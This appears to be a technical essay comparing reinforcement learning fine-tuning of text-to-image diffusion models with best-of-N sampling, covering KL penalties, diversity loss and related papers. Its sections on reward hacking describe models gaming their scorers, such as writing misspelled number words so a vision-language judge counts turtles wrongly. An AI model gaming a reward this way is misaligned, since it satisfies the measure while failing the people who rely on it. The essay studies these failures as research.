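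The third reward was a program, trained on 176,000 human ratings, that predicts how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10. The images that people had rated highest were mostly artworks. During training, the image generator shifted from naturalistic images of animals to artistic drawings of them.

For the prompt "wolf", Black and colleagues give enough detail to estimate roughly how many base images it would take to match DDPO. Fifty base images averaged 5.95, with a standard error of 0.03, and fifty images from a DDPO model averaged 6.63. That standard error implies a standard deviation of 0.03 · √50, or about 0.21, for single images, so the DDPO average is about 3.2 standard deviations above the base model's. If the base scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 base images would average about 6.3, and matching the DDPO average would take around 900 draws. Rounding in the standard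 error alone allows anything from 200 to 10,000 draws, and the real upper tail may not follow a bell curve, but the best of 16 would very likely still fall short.

Training had used 20,000 scored images by then, so someone who wants a single picture of a wolf would do better to generate 900 images and keep the best. Training is worthwhile only for someone who wants many such pictures.

Black and colleagues also tried universal guidance, which leaves the model unchanged and uses the aesthetic predictor to steer each denoising step. It reached an aesthetic score of only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling could produce about 30 images in that time, and on the same bell-curve assumption, the best of them would score 6.4 on average.

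Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that DDPO's original aesthetic results came from a faulty implementation. DDPO's developers gave them a corrected score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images on 45 animal prompts. The wolf figures may be inexact because they may come from the same faulty implementation.

### Training on selected images

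The main alternative to DDPO in these experiments was reward-weighted regression (RWR). In RWR, the model generates a large batch of images and then trains on them like ordinary training images, with more weight on those that scored well. A simpler version trains only on the highest-scoring 10%.

The simpler version is close to teaching a model to imitate best-of-N. If rewards follow a bell curve, the top tenth of images average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 averages 1.77. So if DDPO beats RWR, one might conclude that it also beats best-of-N for moderate values of N.

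DDPO did reach higher rewards than both versions of RWR on file size and beauty, for the same number of scored images. I would not read much into this about the base model, though, and the reason is that RWR can fail in ways that selection can't. -->

RWR's training loss only approximates the objective it is meant to improve, whereas best-of-N returns the selected image itself. DDPO also trained on fresher images, because it updated the model after every 256 images, while RWR did so after every 10,000. Black and colleagues found that updating more often improved RWR up to a point and then made it worse, and RWR never matched DDPO. The comparison shows that DDPO learns better from scored images, but it doesn't show what the base model could have produced with enough draws.

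### Dolphins on bicycles and misspelled turtles

The fourth reward measured how well an image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image in a sentence, and a second program scored how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. The prompts paired 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

The images became much more faithful to the prompts. They also began to look like cartoons, although the reward was not designed to encourage that. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons in the base model's training data, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. If the first explanation is right, reweighting would be enough to cause the change, because the base model's few correct images would already be cartoons and making them more common would produce more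 cartoons.

For some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", the base model had a success rate of zero, so the improvement must have come from training on other prompts. This is a good candidate for a gain that best-of-N could not match, since there was no correct image to pick. But Black and colleagues do not report how many base images they checked, and a model with a true success rate of one in a thousand would often produce no correct images in a small sample.

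The effects spread well beyond the training prompts. The aesthetic model did very well on 38 animals not seen in training, and somewhat less well on 50 everyday objects. The prompt-matching model improved on new activities, such as taking an exam. This isn't always desirable. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

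Black and colleagues also trained a model on prompts that asked for a number of animals, again with LLaVA as the scorer. LLaVA is easily misled by writing inside a picture, and the model learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Best-of-N selection with LLaVA as the judge has the same weakness, but it can choose such an image only if the base model produces one among the N samples. Selection can make an image at most N times as likely, whereas training can turn a very rare mistake into the usual output.

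### Best-of-16 on a learned preference score

Clark and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons with best-of-N on a learned reward. Their method, DRaFT, works backwards from the finished image through the denoising steps to calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the reward. This requires a reward with usable derivatives, which a preference model has. DRaFT is not RL in the sense used here, because RL uses only the reward's value, but it has the same goal, so the results still show how far a reward can move a generator.

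The reward was HPSv2, the preference model that Wang and Ying used as a grader. For best-of-16, Clark and colleagues drew 16 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the one with the highest HPSv2 score. Since HPSv2 also graded the result, this method always picked the image that would get the best grade of the 16.

The base model, Stable Diffusion, averaged 0.2695, and the best version of DRaFT reached 0.3536, above every baseline including best-of-16. Clark and colleagues show best-of-16 in a chart but not in their table of scores, and they did not try a larger N, so we can't tell how many samples from the base model it would take to match DRaFT. The size of the gain suggests a great many. The best of the other generators in their table scored 0.2786, so training raised Stable Diffusion's score by about nine times that generator's lead over the base model.

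Much of that gain was specific to HPSv2. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the model's HPSv2 score rose to only 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain. Two preference models can differ for good reasons, but training on HPSv2 also made the images more colourful and less like photographs, which suggests a problem.

Other gains in the same study would have been easy to get by sampling the base model repeatedly. The base model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while a model trained on several preference scores almost always did. If the base rate was 40%, five draws would contain at least one correct image 92% of the time. In another test, training removed people from pictures of a farmers' market. Most but not all of the base model's pictures had people, so a few draws would have been enough there too.

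### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

A model that draws pure noise instead of a fox has literally gone beyond its base model, because no realistic number of base images would include such a picture, but the picture is useless. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking, a much older problem, as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse.

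He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter definition. A reward is hackable if some model that maximises it does worse than the base model by the standard the reward was supposed to measure. The misspelled turtles are a clear case under this definition, because the reward was supposed to measure counting. The noise images are a less clear case, because Black and colleagues had asked for large files.

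Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in Janus-Pro, which builds an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising. They trained it separately on HPSv2, on an object detector and on a vision-language model that checks whether an image fits its prompt. Training on each reward raised that reward's score and lowered others. HPSv2 gave oversaturated colours and poorer matches to the prompt, and most scores in that run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The other two rewards led to simple, centred objects and less attractive images. All three rewards left distorted shapes and duplicated limbs.

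To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as clean and the other as visibly defective. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognizes a misshapen tennis racket as a tennis racket. These scores would also be of little use to a picker that had to avoid defects.

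The table gives ratings by GPT-4o on a separate benchmark, for versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Beauty, 1B | Beauty, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| HPSv2 and a penalty for defects | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.547 | 0.582 |

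Training the larger model with HPSv2 as the reward made its images prettier but less realistic, as one would expect from reward hacking. The smaller model's images became both prettier and more realistic. A flawed reward can apparently still improve a weak generator, perhaps because the generator's ordinary images have so much wrong with them. A language model rated the images, so people might have judged them differently.

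The last row adds a second reward, from a vision-language model that Hong and colleagues prompted to look for defects. With this addition, realism rose well above the base model's at both sizes, though beauty was somewhat lower than with HPSv2 alone. The earlier loss of realism therefore came from what the first reward left out, and was not an inevitable result of RL.

### Training with and without the KL penalty

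The usual protection is a KL penalty, but Black and colleagues didn't use one. They picked the last checkpoint by eye before the images began to deteriorate, so their best-known pictures come from before that point.

Flow-GRPO's images looked worse without the penalty. He and colleagues measured the difference by training SD3.5-M on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps and scoring the results with preference models not used for the reward. Neither of the two GRPO runs in the table divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the penalty is the intended difference between them.

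| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 0.97 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval score rose by 0.31, but all three preference scores fell below the base model's. With it, the preference scores rose slightly, but GenEval reached only 0.81. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a penalty, so the lower score is probably due to too little training rather than a fixed limit.

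He and colleagues' method, GARDO, applies the penalty to only about a tenth of the images. It selects those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do, on the theory that their rewards are undeserved. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, as ProRL does for language models. GARDO kept the GenEval score at 0.95 and avoided most of the damage, but HPSv3 and PickScore still ended slightly below the base model's values. ImageReward is weaker evidence because it is one of the two scorers GARDO uses to select which images to penalise.

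A strong penalty can also limit gains that people want. He et al. trained SD3.5-M on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO with a penalty of 0.04 succeeded 9%, GRPO without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. They describe this as behaviour the base model lacks.

But a model with a 1% success rate can still produce a correct image if it is sampled enough times. If the rate were the same for every such prompt, choosing from 48 samples with a perfect judge would succeed about as often as generating one image with GARDO. Allowing for rounding, the number of samples could be anywhere from 32 to 96. Finding a usable judge might be harder than generating a correct image, since neither of Bhatnagar's automatic judges could count reliably beyond five.

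Leaving out the penalty may also reduce accuracy on new prompts. In Bhatnagar's tests, the Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained without it was less accurate than the main checkpoint and no more accurate than best-of-16 from the base model. However, Liu and colleagues had reached the same GenEval score with and without the penalty.

DRaFT offers an alternative to the penalty for staying near the base model. It stores what it has learned in a small set of extra weights, which Clark and colleagues multiplied by a number below 1 after training to move part of the way back. When they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, this worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. Their penalty covered only the last denoising step, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

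### Molecules and proteins

Researchers designing molecules and proteins may want samples that the base model rarely produces. Uehara and colleagues tested their feedback-efficient method on biological sequences and molecules as well as images. They point out that the best candidates may have a low probability under the original model, and that many other candidates are not feasible. A scoring program may predict bioactivity for a physically impossible molecule, which has no real bioactivity to measure.

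The costs also differ from those of an image service. Testing a candidate molecule in a laboratory costs much more than generating it on a computer, and a researcher may need only one good molecule. The relevant measure is then the number of tests before the first success, including any used for training or for best-of-N.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good enough. Best-of-N with 1,000 tests then has about a 10% chance of finding one. Suppose instead that the first 500 tests find some partly successful candidates, and training on them multiplies the odds of success by 36. The 1,000 tests together then have an 84% chance of finding a good one. The factor of 36 is only an illustration. If the early tests gave no useful partial scores, training would gain nothing over sampling.

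Reward hacking remains a danger when a program's score replaces a laboratory test as the reward. A program trained on known molecules may give a high score to a strange one simply because its training data contained nothing similar. Uehara and colleagues therefore restrict their search to samples that are plausible under the base model. A laboratory test of the property itself is much harder to exploit, so a researcher who uses one as the reward can let the model move further from such samples.

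## Images that become rarer after reinforcement learning

Probabilities add up to one, so a model that produces some images more often after RL must produce others less often. This does no harm when the images that become rarer are wrong. But correct images can become rare too, and a user who wants one of them may do better with the base model.

### Why one kind of image takes over

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a model's images for a prompt into kinds that differ in composition, lighting or style. Kind k makes up a share w_k of the images and earns an average reward r_k. When training rewards each image on its own, they write the change in each share as

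dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all the images. Kinds that score above average grow, which raises the average, until only the kind with the highest reward is left.

Solving the equation shows that after training for a time t, the ratio between the shares of two kinds of image has changed by a factor of exp(t · d), where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the average reward is 0.82 for frontal portraits, 0.80 for portraits in profile and 0.50 for botched portraits. When the ratio of frontal to botched portraits has grown by a factor of 81, the ratio of frontal to profile portraits has grown by a factor of only 1.3. It takes sixteen times as much training for that second ratio to grow by a factor of 81, which is enough to go from one frontal portrait for every nine profiles to nine for every one. Most of the improvement therefore comes early and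 most of the loss of variety later, which fits the finding that images become alike in the later stages of GRPO training.

With a right-or-wrong reward, exact reweighting preserves the relative proportions of different kinds of correct images, but real training may still change them by chance. If a rare kind doesn't appear in a batch of 24, only the other kinds get reinforced, and these omissions can add up over many rounds.

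A KL penalty gives variety only limited protection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that training estimates the penalty from images the current model draws. Once the model stops drawing some kind of image, that kind no longer affects the estimate, so the penalty doesn't push the model to draw it again. Dropping kinds of image also adds little to the KL divergence. If a model keeps one of six equally common kinds and drops the other five, its KL divergence from the base model is log 6, or 1.79 nats, slightly less than the 1.84 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-16 sampling.

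### How much variety training removes

Liu, Li and colleagues also measured the loss. They trained SD3.5-M on PickScore with several RL methods, including their own, DRIFT, and compared the results with the base model. One of their measures is the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. It takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of n images, divides it by n, and computes

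exp(−Σ_i λ_i · log λ_i)

from the table's eigenvalues λ_i. If the images form groups of identical pictures, and the groups have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares. Two equal groups then give a score of 2, and groups of 75% and 25% give 1.75.

The table also lists DreamSim diversity and recall. DreamSim diversity uses a model of how different two pictures look to people. Recall is roughly the share of the base model's range of images that the trained model still covers. The reward is PickScore on a scale from 0 to 1.

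| Model | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.14 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.13 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.17 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

GRPO halved the Vendi score, and the KL penalty made little difference. DRIFT kept the most variety and reached the highest reward, but it prevented only about a fifth of GRPO's loss in the Vendi score. The paper's average gain of 81% over the other RL methods is in recall, which rose from about 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 1 for the base model.

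These losses come from training on a preference score, which can rate one look slightly above all the others. A reward that only checks whether an image is correct creates less pressure to favor some correct images over others, so it may cause smaller losses.

### Changing the training to keep variety

One of the three changes DRIFT makes to GRPO is to generate twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and train on the half whose rewards are closest together. This removes images with unusually high rewards, which would otherwise shift the whole model towards producing images like them and reduce variety. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method gave 9% to 31% more variety at the same reward, depending on the measure, than choosing images with widely spread rewards.

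The second change adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps. This increased variety by 3% to 15% at the same reward. Adding the noise only when generating test images had no noticeable effect, so the benefit comes from what the model learns.

Finally, each image earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group, which Liu and colleagues spread over the denoising steps. Their claim to have proved that the bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged is doubtful, because by their own calculation the parts add up to a constant times the diversity of the finished image. Training therefore maximises the reward plus a bonus, and the best model for that sum is generally not the best for the reward alone. They also found that a large weight on the bonus held back the main reward.

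DiverseGRPO sorts a prompt's N images into clusters by appearance and gives every image in a cluster of n an extra reward proportional to √(N/n). If 22 of 24 portraits face the camera and 2 are in profile, √(N/n) is 1.04 for each frontal portrait and 3.46 for each profile.

DiverseGRPO also changes when the KL penalty applies. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared their first denoising steps and were then denoised separately. Sharing the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total loss of variety. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest at the start. DiverseGRPO leaves out the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

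With PickScore as the reward, the average DreamSim distance between SD3.5-M's images was 0.152 with the method and 0.128 with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, at nearly the same image quality. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it can't show how much of the loss in diversity the method prevents. The DRIFT experiments, which include the base model, put it at about 23% on their own DreamSim scale.

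A strong penalty that keeps the early steps close to the base model could preserve variety but also limit improvements in the placement of objects. On the prompts that improved most, Bhatnagar traced most of RL's gain to those steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained only on preference scores, so their results don't show whether the penalty limits improvements in placement.

### Rewarding a group for what it covers

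Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of images for covering attributes that the developer lists in advance. If r_d(x) measures how strongly image x shows attribute d, the set earns

Σ_d max_i r_d(x_i)

The maximum comes before the sum, so one image can count for red and another for blue. Wang and Ying's QUPO also rewards sets of images, but only by the best overall score in the set, so a set of nearly identical images can still score well.

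Suppose each image has exactly one of D colours, and the model draws colour d with probability q_d. A set of k images then contains, on average,

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

different colours. At k = 1 this equals 1 whatever the probabilities are, so rewarding single images gives the model no reason to vary its colours. At k = 4, a model that draws red 90% of the time and blue 10% of the time averages 1.34 colours, and one that draws each half the time averages 1.88.

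Onoda and colleagues tested whether RL can widen the range of images SD3.5-M produces, using seven colour scores computed from the pixels. They drew 12 images for each new prompt and averaged the best score for every colour. The average was 0.236 for the base model, 0.227 after training that scored each image separately, and 0.370 after training that scored images in sets of seven. RL can therefore widen a model's range, at least for attributes that somebody has chosen and can measure.

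They also trained the model to vary the apparent race of people in pictures of occupations, using five categories and automatic labels. Their balance score is 1 when the categories are equally common across all the pictures combined. The score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, as measured by a classifier not used in training, while training on single images reached only 0.52. The change within individual prompts was smaller. A set of 16 pictures of one occupation included all five categories 19% of the time, up from 9%. If the model chose each category with equal probability, that figure would be 86%.

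Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only make existing kinds of image more common, because a kind that never appears in training receives no credit. In a simulation with nine kinds, the method raised the rarest from 1% to 11% of images, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 12 draws rose from 11% to 75%.

### Guidance and distillation narrow the output too

Image generators can also lose variety without reward training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, drew 256 images per prompt from SD3.5-Large, a bigger relative of SD3.5-M, at guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7. On GenEval 2, a scale of 7 did best with one draw per prompt. With a few more draws, 3.5 did best and stayed ahead, and eventually even a scale of 1 did better than 7. Strong guidance let the model solve more prompts reliably, but it also left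 more prompts that the model failed on every draw. The effect depends on the model and the scale, since FLUX.1-dev did better at 3.5 than at 1 for every number of draws.

They found the same pattern in image distillation, which trains a student model to generate in a few steps what its teacher generates in many. They tested five student-teacher pairs on four benchmarks. Every student beat its teacher when each had one attempt, but the teacher overtook the student within 256 attempts in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

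Judge errors are unlikely to explain this. When Wang and colleagues paired images with the wrong prompts, the GenEval 2 judge accepted 1 in 3,200. Since a judge accepts near misses more readily than unrelated pictures, they also repeated eight of the comparisons with a stricter rule that required two successes per prompt. In seven of the eight, the teacher still overtook its student, after twice as many draws as before.

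The student's training method makes a large difference. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into four-step students using different methods. DMD2 trains the student to match the teacher's distribution of finished images and to produce images that pass for real photographs. The DMD2 student's images grew more alike during training, and its best-of-64 score rose and then fell. MeanFlow teaches the student the average velocity along the teacher's denoising path. The MeanFlow student's images stayed varied, and it scored higher than the teacher at every number of draws tested, up to 64.

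Matching a teacher's distribution usually means minimising the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The KL penalty in RL uses the same direction, so a student can also drop five of six kinds of image while keeping the divergence small. Lowering the guidance scale to 1 did not prevent DMD2's decline, which suggests that the training method caused at least part of it.

Wang and colleagues did not test any RL-tuned models, so their results can't show that RL narrows the output for the same reasons. They do show that an advantage when generating one image can become a disadvantage when generating many, even without RL. In most comparisons with RL, the base model has already lost some variety because it runs with guidance.

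### Fewer kinds of image but more prompts solved

A model's images for a prompt can become less varied without lowering its pass@k. Wang and colleagues compared SD3.5-Large with its distilled student on three prompts that both models always got right. By a standard measure of image similarity, SD3.5-Large's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

RL can make a model more likely to get hard prompts right while reducing the variety of its images. Suppose the base model draws six kinds of correct image for an easy prompt, each 10% of the time, and gets a hard prompt right once in 1,000 tries. After RL, it might draw one of those six kinds 90% of the time and the other five 1% of the time each, while getting the hard prompt right half the time.

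| In 32 images | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of correct image for the easy prompt, on average | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Chance of solving the easy prompt | 97% or more | 97% or more |
| Chance of solving the hard prompt | 3% | Nearly 100% |

The RL-tuned model is better at solving prompts. But a user who wants a particular rare kind of image for the easy prompt has to generate 100 images on average with the RL-tuned model, compared with 10 with the base model.

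Bhatnagar found that the RL-tuned model solved more of 398 prompts than the base model in up to 128 tries, but that its images for each prompt were more alike. By the Vendi score, 32 images from the base model at a guidance scale of 7 amount to 4.3 clearly different ones, and 32 from the RL-tuned model to 3.1. The RL-tuned model's images were less varied on 85% of the prompts. At a scale of 4.5, where RL training started, the base model scored 4.9, so the total loss from training is larger than the first comparison suggests. These scores can't be compared with the much higher ones in the DRIFT experiments, because a Vendi score depends on the number of images and the measure of similarity.

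Some of this loss is harmless, since a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer kinds of wrong image. Bhatnagar therefore also compared only the correct images, using the 202 prompts for which both models produced at least eight. Eight correct images amounted to 2.6 different ones from the base model and 2.2 from the RL-tuned model. Prompts on which RL improved accuracy more also tended to lose more variety, but the link was weak.

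The drop among correct images is evidence against exact reweighting, which would keep the relative proportions of those images the same. It isn't conclusive, because the judges that selected these images differ from the reward that trained the model. If the reward rejected some images that the judges accept, reweighting would make those images rarer too. A cleaner test would be to score the same images with the training reward and compare only those that get the maximum score.
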